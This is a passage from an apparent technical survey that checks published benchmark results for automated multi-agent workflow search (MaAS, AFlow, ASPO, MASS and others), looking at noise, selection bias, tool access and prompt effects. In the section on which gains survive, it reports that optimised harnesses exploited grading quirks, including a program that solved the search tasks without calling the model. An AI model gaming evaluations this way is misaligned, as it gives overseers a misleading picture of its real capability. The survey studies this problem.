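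In ordinary training, a gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each weight to reduce the error. Operators consist of prompts, code and tools, so MaAS cannot calculate such a gradient for them and uses a textual gradient instead. A language model writes a critique of an operator, and MaAS follows it to change the operator's prompt, temperature or internal structure, for example by splitting one step into two. In a hypothetical critique of Self-Refine, the model might write that the reviewing call approves almost every draft and should solve the problem again before judging. Part of the code for these changes comes from ADAS, so a MaAS training run includes a search much like that of ADAS, but over operators rather than whole agents.

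### The 2025 results

All the figures below are for GPT-4o mini. Like AFlow, MaAS uses a fifth of each benchmark for the search and the rest for testing. MultiArith is another set of school arithmetic problems.

| Benchmark | Plain call | Self-consistency | AFlow | MaAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.45 | 87.57 | 91.16 | 92.30 |
| MATH | 46.29 | 47.91 | 51.28 | 51.82 |
| MultiArith | 96.85 | 96.58 | 96.22 | 98.80 |
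| HumanEval | 87.08 | 88.60 | 90.93 | 92.85 |
| MBPP | 71.83 | 73.60 | 81.67 | 82.17 |
| Average | 77.50 | 78.85 | 82.25 | 83.59 |

MaAS beat self-consistency by 4.7 points on average and AFlow by 1.3. (The average of 77.50 for the plain call looks like an error, as its five scores average 77.90.) The lead over AFlow comes to only two or three problems on each of MATH, HumanEval and MBPP, and Zhang, Niu and colleagues don't report the spread between runs. They also ran AFlow with GPT-4o mini as its optimiser instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using the same model throughout for both systems makes the comparison fairer in one sense, but it probably lowered AFlow's scores.

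The choice of layer count may also have raised the score slightly. MaAS scored 89.5% on HumanEval with two layers and 92.8% with four, while further layers increased the cost with little gain in accuracy. The four-layer figure matches the test score in the table, which suggests that Zhang, Niu and colleagues chose the number of layers using the test questions.

MaAS and AFlow differ much more in cost than in accuracy. On MATH, answering the 486 test questions cost $0.42 with MaAS and $1.66 with AFlow, and training cost $3.38 with MaAS and $22.50 with AFlow. Most of the saving in training comes from running fewer workflows. One pass of MaAS over the 119 training questions, with four workflows each, takes 476 runs, while a full AFlow search takes about 11,900.

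However, the dollar amounts for MaAS don't match its token counts. For AFlow and the four other systems in the cost comparison, the dollar amounts equal the token counts multiplied by GPT-4o mini's list prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, MaAS's tokens would cost about $0.71 for inference and $1.89 for training. The reason for the difference is unclear. MaAS would still be much cheaper than AFlow, at 43% of the inference cost instead of the 25% implied by the reported amounts. It used about 4,500 tokens per question, and AFlow used about 9,600.

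The cost table doesn't include a plain call or self-consistency, so the saving is only relative to other elaborate workflows. A single call would almost certainly be cheaper than any of them.

### Which part does the work

Zhang, Niu and colleagues removed three parts of MaAS in turn. Costs are in thousandths of a dollar per question.

| Version | HumanEval score | HumanEval cost | MATH score | MATH cost |
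|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MaAS | 92.85 | 1.01 | 51.82 | 0.86 |
| No textual gradient | 90.17 | 0.09 | 48.23 | 0.84 |
| No early exit | 91.44 | 1.67 | 51.53 | 1.04 |
| No cost term | 92.94 | 1.38 | 51.19 | 1.28 |

Removing the textual gradient lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on HumanEval and 3.6 on MATH. Removing early exit lowered accuracy on HumanEval by 1.4 points, which is about two problems. In the other tests, removing early exit or the cost term changed accuracy by less than a point. Removing either one made the workflows 21% to 65% more expensive.

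Rewriting the operators seems to account for much of the accuracy, and choosing a workflow per question for much of the saving. The MATH figures support this fairly well. Without the textual gradient, MaAS scored 48.2 on MATH, only 0.3 points above self-consistency, so choosing among stock operators for each question was barely better than taking five votes on every question. This fits the finding in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) that automated search often rediscovers this kind of voting. On HumanEval the stock operators did better, at 1.6 points above self-consistency, although that is again a difference of about two problems.

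Results on benchmarks that MaAS was not trained on also suggest that much of its gain comes from better prompts and more samples, which would help almost anywhere. A supernet trained on HumanEval scored 50.3 on MATH, compared with 51.8 for one trained on MATH itself and 46.3 for a plain call, so about 70% of the gain carried over from programming to mathematics. On GSM8K, the supernet trained on MATH scored 92.8, slightly higher than the 92.3 of the one trained on GSM8K. If much of the gain came from learning which kinds of question need which operators, it should depend more on the training questions.

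Zhang, Niu and colleagues also found gains when they trained the supernet with GPT-4o mini and then used it with two open models. For Qwen-2.5-72b, it added 4.5 points on HumanEval and 5.6 on MATH. For Llama-3.1-70b, which scored lowest when called directly, it added 5.2 points on HumanEval and 11.0 on MATH.

The ablation doesn't show how much accuracy the routing adds, because it has no version that rewrites the operators but sends every question through the same workflow. Removing early exit or the cost term doesn't test this, since the controller still picks operators for each question in both cases. Routing may add some accuracy, since the four-layer version beat the two-layer one by over three points and the controller decides what goes into the extra layers.

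The textual gradient also changes prompts, temperature and structure together, and the ablation removes all three at once. The results therefore can't separate the effect of a better instruction to "check the units" from the effect of a new verification step.

The HumanEval cost without the textual gradient is also odd. It is 0.09, an eleventh of the full system's cost, while removing the gradient on MATH saved almost nothing. If the figure is right, the textual gradient made each HumanEval question eleven times as expensive for a gain of 2.7 points, but it may be a misprint.

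Noise in the scores may also limit MaAS. Yang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Agentic Architecture Search*, argue that one run of a workflow may not show how good it is, and that a raw score mixes the workflow's quality with the question's difficulty. Their system, RAAS, builds on the code of MaAS but compares several workflows on the same question and runs each several times. When Xu, Fan and colleagues tested both, RAAS averaged 72.16 and MaAS 72.18. So either noise was not what limited MaAS, or the extra runs did not remove enough of it.

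### GAIA and access to tools

MaAS's largest gain was on GAIA, where it scored 20.69% and GPT-4o mini alone scored 4.65%. GPT-4, a larger model, scored 4.05%, AFlow scored 8.00%, and ADAS scored 6.69%. These gaps are much larger than those on mathematics and code, but they measure something different, because many GAIA questions ask for facts that the model can only find by looking them up.

MaAS's ReAct operator has web search, a code interpreter and an external knowledge base. The two bare models had no tools. For the other systems, Zhang, Niu and colleagues list settings such as the model and the number of search rounds, but not which tools each had on GAIA. AFlow's published operators can run Python but can't search the web. If the GAIA run used those operators, AFlow had no way to answer many of the questions, however good its workflow search was. TapeAgent and Sibyl, two agent frameworks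 built for using tools, scored 16.61% and 15.61%, much closer to MaAS than to AFlow.

The GAIA scores may not all come from the same questions either. GAIA has 165 validation questions and 301 test questions. The 4.65% for plain GPT-4o mini is 14 out of 301, and TapeAgent's score is 50 out of 301, but the 4.85% for AutoGPT, another agent framework, is 8 out of 165. The MaAS dataset table lists 372 GAIA test questions, so some of the baseline scores were probably copied from elsewhere.

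MaAS's advantage on GAIA did not appear in a second comparison. Xu, Ke and colleagues found that MaAS scored 22.2% on GAIA's easiest level and 7.1% on the next, the same as GPT-4o mini alone. The samples were tiny, since the scores fit 2 of 9 questions and 1 of 14. Their own system builds a new workflow after each stage of a task. With a set of four agents that included web search, it scored 14.2% on the second level. With three more agents, one of which could use a web browser, it scored 42.9%, about four more of the 14 questions. The system also had a judging step that could run its own web searches. Tool access therefore probably explains much of this gain too, though the other two new agents may have contributed.

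Kong, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow-R1*, offer a cleaner test of search, because they ran nearly the same system with and without it. They train a language model to choose one operator at a time and to read each result before choosing the next. On seven question-answering benchmarks, with Qwen2.5-32B, the average scores were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain call | 24.3 |
| MaAS | 27.3 |
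| Chain of thought | 29.8 |
| Self-consistency | 30.4 |
| AFlow | 32.1 |
| Workflow-R1 without search | 33.1 |
| Workflow-R1 with search | 50.7 |

Without a search tool, Workflow-R1 scored one point higher than AFlow, and adding the tool raised its score by another 17.6 points. MaAS without tools did worse here than a single chain-of-thought call, as one would expect on questions that mainly test what a model remembers. The 17.6-point gain does not perfectly isolate the effect of the search tool, because Kong, Qu and colleagues changed the weights of the model that builds the workflows and may have trained the versions with and without the tool differently.

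An evaluator who sees a 16-point jump on GAIA should therefore first check what each system could connect to. The gain is real and useful, but when it comes from a system that gives the model a search engine, it is a poor measure of how much a better arrangement of calls helps.

### Per-question workflows in 2026

Several systems from 2026 keep MaAS's aim of one workflow per question and change how the controller learns. Two of their papers report comparisons with MaAS on GPT-4o mini. The rows of this table use different benchmarks, so results can only be compared within a row.

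| New system | Plain call | Chain of thought | Self-consistency | AFlow | MaAS | New system's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPO | 65.17 | 71.63 | not tested | 70.98 | 72.18 | 78.19 |
| FlowMAS | 71.45 | 72.47 | 73.28 | 77.32 | 79.47 | 81.40 |

ASPO, a system by Xu, Fan and colleagues, uses the same ten operators as their MaAS baseline, so its 6.0-point lead comes from how it trains the controller. MaAS scores a workflow as a whole, which rewards useless steps in workflows that happen to succeed. ASPO rewards the choice of each step according to how much that step improved the answer. It also trains more on questions that it solves only some of the time. Removing the step-by-step rewards lowered the score by 3.1 points on average over three benchmarks, and returning to a uniform choice of training questions lowered it by 2.7.

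In a five-layer comparison on MATH, answer quality with MaAS rose through the first four layers, mostly in the first step, and then fell slightly in the fifth. With ASPO, it rose at every layer.

The comparison lacks a self-consistency baseline. In these tests, MaAS scored only 0.6 points higher than a single chain-of-thought call. DyLAN, an older method that picks members for a team of agents, scored higher than MaAS, at 74.06.

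ASPO's training scores also overstate its gains. On the MATH questions used for training, the new way of choosing questions raised accuracy from 59.5% to 74.3%. On the test questions, ASPO scored 57.9%, compared with 53.7% for MaAS. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but ASPO's 16-point drop from training to test suggests that much of the improvement was specific to the training questions.

*FlowMAS* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the controller with a generative flow network, a type of model first used to propose candidate molecules. The network builds a workflow one step at a time and learns to produce each workflow with a probability proportional to its reward, so it keeps exploring many good designs instead of settling on one. During training it also gets rewards for unfamiliar structures and for steps whose inputs complement each other. Averaged over five runs, FlowMAS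 beat MaAS by 1.9 points and self-consistency by 8.1.

The self-consistency baseline is probably too weak here, because Wang, Liang and colleagues ran every method at a temperature of 0.2, which leaves little variety among the answers to vote on. On HumanEval and MATH, the self-consistency scores were identical in all five runs.

Their most telling test of MaAS's central idea adds irrelevant operators. They ran MaAS, AFlow and FlowMAS on HumanEval with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, first with ten operators and then with up to ten more that have little to do with programming, such as one that criticises rhetoric or one that writes stories. With twenty operators, MaAS's score fell from 62.7% to 59.5%, FlowMAS's from 69.6% to 65.6% and AFlow's from 65.1% to 58.8%. A controller that reliably matched operators to questions would learn to ignore the irrelevant ones. With them added, MaAS solved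 about four fewer of the 131 problems, and its training used almost three times as many tokens.

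## One method, three published scores

AFlow has become a standard baseline for newer systems, so other research groups have also run it with GPT-4o mini on the same benchmarks. Zhang, Niu and colleagues ran it when testing MaAS. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) adds a third set of results from its tests of OneFlow, a system that searches for cheaper workflows. Each cell below gives the scores of a plain call and of AFlow, followed by the gain in points.

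| Benchmark | AFlow paper | MaAS paper | OneFlow paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 87.0 → 94.7 (+7.7) | 87.08 → 90.93 (+3.9) | 89.1 → 90.1 (+1.0) |
| MBPP | 71.8 → 83.4 (+11.6) | 71.83 → 81.67 (+9.8) | 72.6 → 78.8 (+6.2) |
| GSM8K | 92.7 → 93.5 (+0.8) | 87.45 → 91.16 (+3.7) | 87.0 → 93.6 (+6.6) |
| MATH | 48.6 → 56.2 (+7.6) | 46.29 → 51.28 (+5.0) | 51.3 → 55.6 (+4.3) |
| Average gain | +6.9 | +5.6 | +4.5 |

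(Zhang, Niu and colleagues print the MATH gain as 4.91, but their two scores differ by 4.99.)

All twelve gains are positive, so AFlow seems to help, but the size of the gain varies. On HumanEval it shrinks from 7.7 points to 1.0, while on GSM8K it grows from 0.8 to 6.6.

On GSM8K, AFlow scored almost the same in its own paper (93.5) and in the OneFlow tests (93.6). The plain call scored 5.7 points lower in the OneFlow tests, which accounts for nearly all of AFlow's larger gain over it there. The test set has about 1,055 questions, so 5.7 points is about 60 questions, far too many to be explained by chance. On MBPP, the three plain-call scores are within a point of each other, but AFlow's score varies by 4.6 points.

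### What differed between the experiments

At least five things could have moved these scores.

- **The optimiser model.** Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write AFlow's workflows, Zhang, Niu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, and the OneFlow tests used Claude 4.0 Sonnet. Zhou and colleagues, who built the 2025 workflow optimiser MASS, report that AFlow's instructions worked properly only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That fits the MaAS paper, where AFlow scored lower on all four benchmarks than in its own paper. It may also explain why the newer Claude 4.0 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor overall.
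- **Temperature.** GPT-4o mini ran at temperature 0 in the AFlow and OneFlow tests and at 1 in the MaAS tests. The higher setting can help a voting step, and it also makes every score noisier.
- **Prompts.** Each search writes its own prompts, and in AFlow's MATH log the wording alone could move the same idea by more than five points.
- **Questions.** Zhang and colleagues split each benchmark at random with a fixed seed. A group that splits it differently tests on different questions, which matters most on a set as small as HumanEval.
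- **Baseline code.** Each group decides what a plain call says and how to read an answer out of the reply.

Each group changed several of these at once, so the published scores cannot show how much each one mattered.

### Baselines that move by more than ten points

Self-consistency and ADAS vary even more than AFlow does.

| Benchmark and method | AFlow paper | MaAS paper | OneFlow paper |
|---|---|---|---|
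| GSM8K, plain call | 92.7 | 87.45 | 87.0 |
| GSM8K, self-consistency | 92.7 | 87.57 | 92.6 |
| MATH, plain call | 48.6 | 46.29 | 51.3 |
| MATH, self-consistency | 50.4 | 47.91 | 37.7 |
| MATH, ADAS | 35.4 | 43.18 | not tested |
| MBPP, ADAS | 53.4 | 68.13 | not tested |

The OneFlow paper's self-consistency scores are unexpected. At temperature 0, voting should score about the same as a single chain-of-thought call, but it raised the GSM8K score from 87.1 to 92.6 and lowered the MATH score from 50.9 to 37.7. The cause is probably the code that extracts and compares answers, since MATH answers are often fractions or expressions that can be written in several ways. AFlow's lead over self-consistency on MATH is 5.8 points in its own paper, 3.4 in the MaAS paper and 17.9 in the OneFlow paper. Whatever caused the low self-consistency score, it makes the OneFlow lead a very poor measure of AFlow.

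The same OneFlow table gives chain of thought and a debate between personas identical average scores on five of six benchmarks, so one row may contain copied figures. The MaAS paper may also contain copied figures. Its MBPP scores for the plain call, chain of thought and self-consistency all match AFlow's to one decimal place, although the two papers report different temperatures.

ADAS's scores suffer most when competing researchers run it. It did poorly in the AFlow paper and again in the MaAS paper, where it scored below a plain call on all five benchmarks. Its two MBPP scores differ by almost 15 points. These results seem to reflect problems with the runs more than the quality of the method. Researchers have much less reason to tune a competitor's system carefully than their own.

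### One problem is 0.76 points

HumanEval has 164 problems. Of these, 33 are used for validation and 131 for testing, so each test problem is worth 0.76 points. AFlow therefore solves ten more problems than a plain call in its own paper, five more in the MaAS paper and about one more in the OneFlow paper.

These averages don't show how many problems the workflow fixed and how many it broke, and the strength of the evidence from a ten-problem gain depends on both. The workflow might have fixed ten problems that the plain call got wrong and broken none. Two equally good systems would produce a result that lopsided about 0.2% of the time. It might instead have fixed 25 problems and broken 15, for the same net gain. Two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time. A table of per-question results would show how many problems the workflow fixed and broke.

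Zhang and colleagues chose GSM8K for their test without operators because it has more questions than the other benchmarks, so small-sample fluctuations matter less.

Repeating a test shows how much of a score comes from randomness in the model's output, which remains even at temperature 0. In *CoTrace* (2026), the same harness and frozen weights solved 61 of 102 terminal tasks in one evaluation and 66 in another, both at temperature 0. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports ten evaluations of one unchanged harness on the same twenty games, with scores from 43.4 to 55.4 and a standard deviation of 4.0.

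The OneFlow paper gives standard deviations over three trials, and AFlow's on HumanEval is 0.0. This suggests that the trials re-ran one finished workflow. If so, the standard deviation leaves out the variation between searches, which is probably larger. AFlow's HumanEval score differs by 4.6 points between its own paper and the OneFlow paper.

### The best of twenty

If twenty workflows all have a true accuracy of 60% and each gets its own 100 validation questions, luck alone can lift the best score to about 69%. Giving every workflow the same questions removes part of that luck, because none can draw an easier set. If every workflow always gets 40 of the 100 shared questions right and 20 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 40, only those 40 can make the scores differ. The standard deviation then falls from 4.9 points to 3.2, and the best of the twenty scores about 66% on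 average. Running each workflow five times, as AFlow does, cuts the standard deviation to 1.4 points and lowers the best score to about 62.6%.

AFlow's filter, which keeps the validation questions with the most variable scores, has the opposite effect. In this example it would keep only the 40 even-chance questions, and the winner would score 56.6% on them although its true accuracy there is 50%. The filter doesn't change how well the search picks workflows, because real differences between workflows also show up mostly on those 40 questions, but it makes the reported validation score more inflated.

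Neither remedy helps if a workflow really suits the validation questions and not the rest. If a validation set happens to contain a lot of geometry, a workflow tuned for geometry will still score well on it over five runs.

A separate test set corrects the reported score but can't improve the choice, because the search is already over. Suppose one of the twenty workflows has a true score of 63% and the others 60%. With one run each on the 100 shared questions, the search picks the better workflow only about one time in five. With five runs each, it picks that workflow about three times in five. In the remaining cases, the test set gives an accurate score of 60% for a workflow that the search should not have picked.

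The bias is about as large in real experiments. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) estimates from repeated tests of small coding agents that the leader among five equally good variants is ahead by 2.4 points on average, and the leader of two by 1.2. With the same noise, the leader of twenty would be about 4 points ahead. Selection may also explain why ADAS rarely improves steadily. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, ADAS's validation accuracy on GPQA Diamond often peaked early and then fell back or levelled off, as expected if the peak was partly luck.

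### How often gains repeat

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measurement so far, with 1,030 independent searches across seven methods, six models and four agent benchmarks. The methods change prompts, written skills, memories or harnesses rather than AFlow-style workflows, and the tasks are longer and noisier than GSM8K questions. The results are therefore a guide to AFlow but can't be applied to it directly.

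Repeating both the searches and the evaluations let Zeng and colleagues separate two sources of variation. Evaluation noise, σ, is how much the score of one finished harness changes when it runs again. Search variation, τ, is how much the true quality of the result changes when the whole search runs again. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points between two methods, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each method needs about

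N = 2 · ((1.96 + 0.84) / Δ)² · (τ² + σ²)

independent searches. On Terminal-Bench the two sources together give a typical standard deviation of about 4.1 points. For a difference of 3.4 points, N is 2 × 0.68 × 16.8, or about 23 searches per method. The same calculation gives 5 searches on SpreadsheetBench, a spreadsheet benchmark with less noise. For a difference of 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench, it gives 181.

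Zeng and colleagues chose 3.4 points because it is the median lead of a new method over its strongest competitor across 171 results in nine papers. None of those results included an estimate of variance, and only six were averages over more than one search. With one search per method, the top-scoring of four methods on Terminal-Bench would actually be the best 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. On the three less noisy benchmarks, it would be the best 51% to 73% of the time.

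The searches have the same problem. Over sixteen runs on Terminal-Bench, scores recorded during the search rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When Zeng and colleagues ran the same versions again eight times per task, the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. In a separate test on 100 candidate skills, picking the better of two by its score on one run was right 49.7% of the time. Some skills were better than others, but the search could not reliably identify them. The best skill in a similar pool beat the pool's average by 8.3 points over 160 test runs, although that lead includes some selection luck.

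Comparisons between whole agents have the same limit. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared two agents running on the same model by their average scores over three runs, and the weaker agent scored higher in 28% to 44% of possible draws.

### Which gains survive

Some gains repeat when the search is rerun. The harness optimiser in *AutoSaddler* (2026) beat the default agent on 112 held-out assistant tasks by 9.2 points after one search and 7.1 points after another. Meta-Harness, a rival optimiser, gained nothing in either of its two searches. *RRSI* (2026) reports a full repeat of every search, in which each set of tasks improved both times and average scores on unfamiliar tasks were 43.6 and 43.7. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), where one model builds a scaffold for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the average gain is 27.5 points and the average standard deviation between repeated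 builds is 3.6, though one setting had a range of 20 points. The largest spreads came from scaffolds that answer questions with hand-coded rules, where a single mistake in a rule can lower the score by tens of points.

A gain that can be reproduced may still have little to do with better problem-solving. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest published gains and found that adding one sentence to the original prompt recovered a median of 90% of the improvement. The sentence usually exploited a quirk of the grading or the benchmark version. After they fixed the evaluations, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

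Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result by a different method in *Harness-Delta Attribution*. In 21 of 25 harness searches, the gains on the search questions were too large to be noise. To explain the gains, they removed the benchmark-specific tricks from each harness and gave the original harness the same amount of computation. On average, 54% of the gain came from the tricks and 14% from the extra computation. In the most extreme case, the search for a very small model produced a 503-line program that solved every household task in the search set without calling the model, so it would pass any test of repeatability on those tasks.

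A gain shown on one set of tasks can also remain unproven on others. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, a new version of an agent succeeded in 21 more runs than the old one across 128 coding tasks, a lead of 2.9 standard deviations. The tasks came from only 19 code repositories, and when the test allowed for differences between them, the p-value was 0.04, above the experiment's significance threshold of 0.025.

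AFlow's most secure gain is on MBPP. In all three papers, it beat the plain call by at least 6.2 points, or about 21 of the 341 test problems, and self-consistency by at least 6.9. Much of that gain probably comes from AFlow being able to run one of the grading tests before answering. The MATH gain is probably real too, at 4.3 to 7.6 points over a plain call, but its size over self-consistency is unclear because one of the three self-consistency baselines seems to be broken. On GSM8K, AFlow's gain over self-consistency is 0.8 and 1.0 points in two papers and 3.6 in the third, so most of the large gain in the OneFlow paper disappears when the comparison is with self-consistency. The HumanEval gain ranges from one problem to ten and could be close to zero. MaAS's average lead of 1.3 points over AFlow is within the noise, since AFlow's score on a single benchmark varied by up to 4.9 points between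 papers.

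## Prompts, topology and separate agents: which part matters

Repeating a search can confirm a gain, but it does not show whether the prompts, the topology or extra calls produced it. Four studies get closer to an answer by changing one part of a workflow while keeping most of it fixed. They cover the prompts, the topology, and whether a workflow needs separate agents when the same model plays all of them.

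### MASS: prompts, then topology, then prompts again

*Multi-Agent Design* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) presents MASS, which optimises prompts and topology in separate stages, so its scores can be compared stage by stage. MASS assembles workflows from five blocks: parallel solvers whose answers go to a vote, a reviewer that criticises an answer, a debate between solvers, a summariser for long documents, and a step that runs code.

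In stage 1, MASS first optimises a single agent's prompt with MIPRO, which tries combinations of instructions and solved examples and keeps the combination that scores best on the validation questions. It then does the same for the smallest version of each block, such as two solvers and one debater, and records the block's validation score divided by the single agent's score.

Stage 2 searches topologies while the prompts stay fixed. The recorded ratios set how likely each block is to be included, and small differences in the ratios change these probabilities a lot. With only two blocks, one scoring 10% above the single agent and the other scoring the same as it, MASS would include the first with a probability of 88% and the second with a probability of 12%. MASS samples ten designs with a cap on the number of agents, tests each three times on the validation questions and keeps the best.

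Stage 3 runs the prompt optimiser again, this time on all the winning workflow's prompts together, because one agent's output is another's input.

The table gives average test scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro over eight tasks in mathematics, reading and programming. The averages are calculated from the individual task scores and differ from the printed averages by up to about half a point.

| After this step | What changed | Average score | Gain |
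|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | | 63.5 | |
| Prompt optimisation of the single agent | Prompt | 68.0 | +4.5 |
| Stage 1 (best single block) | Prompts, plus extra agents or tools | 74.2 | +6.2 |
| Stage 2 | Topology | 77.3 | +3.2 |
| Stage 3 | Prompts | 78.8 | +1.5 |

Prompt changes alone account for 5.9 of the 15.3 points and topology changes alone for 3.2. The largest gain, 6.2 points, combines the two, because the best block in stage 1 has both better prompts and more agents than the single agent before it. More than half of that gain comes from the three programming tasks, where the winning workflows all run code. On MBPP the score rose by 13.3 points at this step, after prompt optimisation of the single agent had lowered it by 1.8. MASS's code runner uses the public test cases, so this looks similar to AFlow's gain on MBPP, much of which probably came from access to a test.

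### One good prompt against nine votes

Zhou and colleagues compared a single agent with an optimised prompt against workflows that add agents with stock prompts on MATH. For the same number of tokens, the optimised prompt gave higher accuracy than voting, self-review or debate. Adding votes to the optimised agent raised its accuracy further, while the workflows with stock prompts levelled off much earlier.

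The final topology that MASS chose for MATH was nine parallel solvers and a vote, in other words self-consistency with a better prompt. That makes it possible to set the two effects side by side:

| MATH, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Stock prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 71.7 | 79.3 |
| Nine calls and a vote | 77.3 | 84.7 |

The optimised prompt adds 7.7 points to a single call and 7.3 to a nine-call vote. The vote adds 5.7 points with the stock prompt and 5.3 with the optimised one. The two gains are roughly additive, and the prompt gives the larger one with a ninth of the calls, though each call has a longer prompt. The test set has only 100 questions, so a difference of a point or two between these gains is not meaningful, and the optimised prompts in the two rows are not identical.

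MIPRO rewrites a prompt's instructions and also adds solved examples. The examples seemed to matter more in a separate test with the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. The chain-of-thought baseline scored 66.7% on MATH. MASS scored 73.3% with APE, an optimiser that rewrites only instructions. MASS scored 78.2% with DSPy's selection of examples and 81.0% with MIPRO.

Some of the gain also comes from repairing weak starting prompts. The starting agent in the stage-by-stage table scored 62.3% on MATH, while the chain-of-thought baseline scored 71.7%, although both ask the model to think step by step. These two hand-written prompts for a single call differ by 9.3 points, more than nine votes add. Prompt optimisation gains 17 points over the weaker prompt and 7.7 over the stronger one.

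Prompts can fail for trivial reasons when they are moved to another model. When Zhou and colleagues ran the templates written for Gemini on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the debate workflow scored 0.0% on MBPP, while a single call scored 67.5%. Debate alone would not make the model fail every problem, so the last agent most likely returned its code in a form that the grader could not run.

### The same prompt optimiser on five topologies

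*MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) tests whether prompt optimisation helps equally across topologies, which MASS leaves open. It uses GEPA, an optimiser in which a strong model reads records of past runs and rewrites the prompt. Bai and Shi's version for teams revises one agent's prompt at a time. Each team had four agents running on Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning mode off.

The study compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements. Independent agents answer separately and vote. Sequential agents pass their work down a chain. In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out subtasks and collects the results, and in a decentralised team, every agent reads every other agent's messages before a final vote. The table shows scores on API-Bank and averages over nine tasks, before and after optimisation. API-Bank tests whether a model calls the right software function with the right arguments.

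| Topology | API-Bank | Change | Average of nine tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 77 → 79 | +2 | 49.9 → 54.1 | +4.2 |
| Independent | 74 → 76 | +2 | 58.3 → 57.8 | −0.5 |
| Sequential | 61 → 70 | +9 | 58.4 → 58.9 | +0.5 |
| Centralised | 77 → 72 | −5 | 56.2 → 57.8 | +1.6 |
| Decentralised | 65 → 68 | +3 | 59.0 → 61.3 | +2.3 |

On API-Bank, the same optimiser raised the score by 9 points on one topology and lowered it by 5 on another. If that is right, prompts cannot matter more than topology in general, because the value of a prompt change depends on the topology. The starting scores on API-Bank also differ by 16 points between topologies, a larger gap than any prompt change produced. Over the nine tasks, all four kinds of team with their original prompts beat the single agent with an optimised prompt, which is the opposite of the MASS result on MATH.

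But the topologies started with different prompts, because a model wrote a new set for every combination of benchmark and topology. On MATH, the single agent scored 49% and four independent agents with a vote scored 76%. Voting alone can hardly explain this 27-point gain, since four samples at a temperature of 0.2 are nearly alike, and nine samples that varied more added under six points in the MASS experiment. The single agent probably had a worse starting prompt, in which case some of the apparent effect of topology comes from wording.

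The effects of prompt optimisation are noisy too. GEPA had 25 training questions and 25 validation questions for each combination, and Bai and Shi kept the new prompts only if they beat the old ones on validation, where each question is worth four points. The independent team's new prompts for MATH passed this check but lowered its test score from 76% to 60%. Some runs in a later comparison of message formats appear to repeat the main set-up, since three of the four teams have almost the same starting scores on HotpotQA in both. Optimisation changed the centralised team's HotpotQA score by −9 points in the main runs and +1 in the later runs, and the decentralised team's by +12 and −2.

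So the reversal on API-Bank might not repeat either. The benchmark does show fairly well that prompt optimisation carries over poorly from one agent to several. The average gain was largest for the single agent. On the two tasks where Bai and Shi varied team size, it also fell as teams grew, from +2.4 points with two agents to −2.1 with ten.

The optimised prompts suggest one reason. For a coordinator that fixes software bugs, the original prompt lists three tools for delegating work to the other agents. The optimised prompt omits all three and adds two others, for writing files and running commands. The set-up keeps the available tools fixed, so the coordinator probably can't call the two added tools. Such a mistake can do more harm in a centralised team than with a single agent, because the coordinator may stop delegating work to the other agents.

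Bai and Shi also found larger gains when agents had to exchange messages in a fixed format. With GEPA, the average rose by 4.3 points with the fixed format and by 1.6 with free text. However, the fixed format started lower, so most of its gain made up for that, and the two finished almost level, at 22.1 and 22.8 respectively. With MIPRO, the fixed format finished ahead, by 24.1 to 21.3.

### Renaming the operators and removing the examples

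Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Search When You Can Transfer?*, tested topology in a different way. Given a new task, their system, SWIFT, has GPT-4o mini write a workflow in a single call instead of searching for one. The prompt contains a description of the task, the available operators, and workflows that earlier searches found for other tasks. It also contains two sets of rules drawn from the logs of those searches: general design advice, and "output contracts", which specify the form in which a step must return its answer. On GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and MBPP, these workflows averaged 82.0, compared with 73.2 for a plain call.

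Du and colleagues then damaged one part of this input at a time. The plain-call scores in the first row come from the MaAS paper's tests, so small differences from them mean little.

| What the model saw when writing the workflow | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Plain call, no workflow) | 87.45 | 46.29 | 87.08 | 71.83 | 73.2 |
| Everything | 94.31 | 55.14 | 95.42 | 83.28 | 82.0 |
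| No design advice | 88.82 | 49.59 | 93.13 | 81.53 | 78.3 |
| No output contracts | 89.86 | 50.41 | 90.84 | 80.65 | 77.9 |
| Random strings as operator names | 89.67 | 49.59 | 91.60 | 77.51 | 77.1 |
| Example workflows from the wrong field | 89.29 | 47.74 | 87.02 | 70.38 | 73.6 |
| No example workflows | 91.19 | 2.47 | 84.73 | 72.43 | 62.7 |
| Example workflows with their lines shuffled | 89.38 | 0.00 | 89.31 | 69.50 | 62.1 |

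Replacing the operator names with random strings tests how much the names contribute. It removes the clue that a name like "Test" or "Ensemble" gives about a step's purpose, although the code still shows which outputs go where. Scores fell by 4.9 points on average. (The paper's text reports a loss of under 5 points on every benchmark, but the table shows losses of 5.6 on MATH and 5.8 on MBPP.) Because the model kept over 93% of the full score, Du and colleagues conclude that it learns the topology of the examples and not the meaning of the labels.

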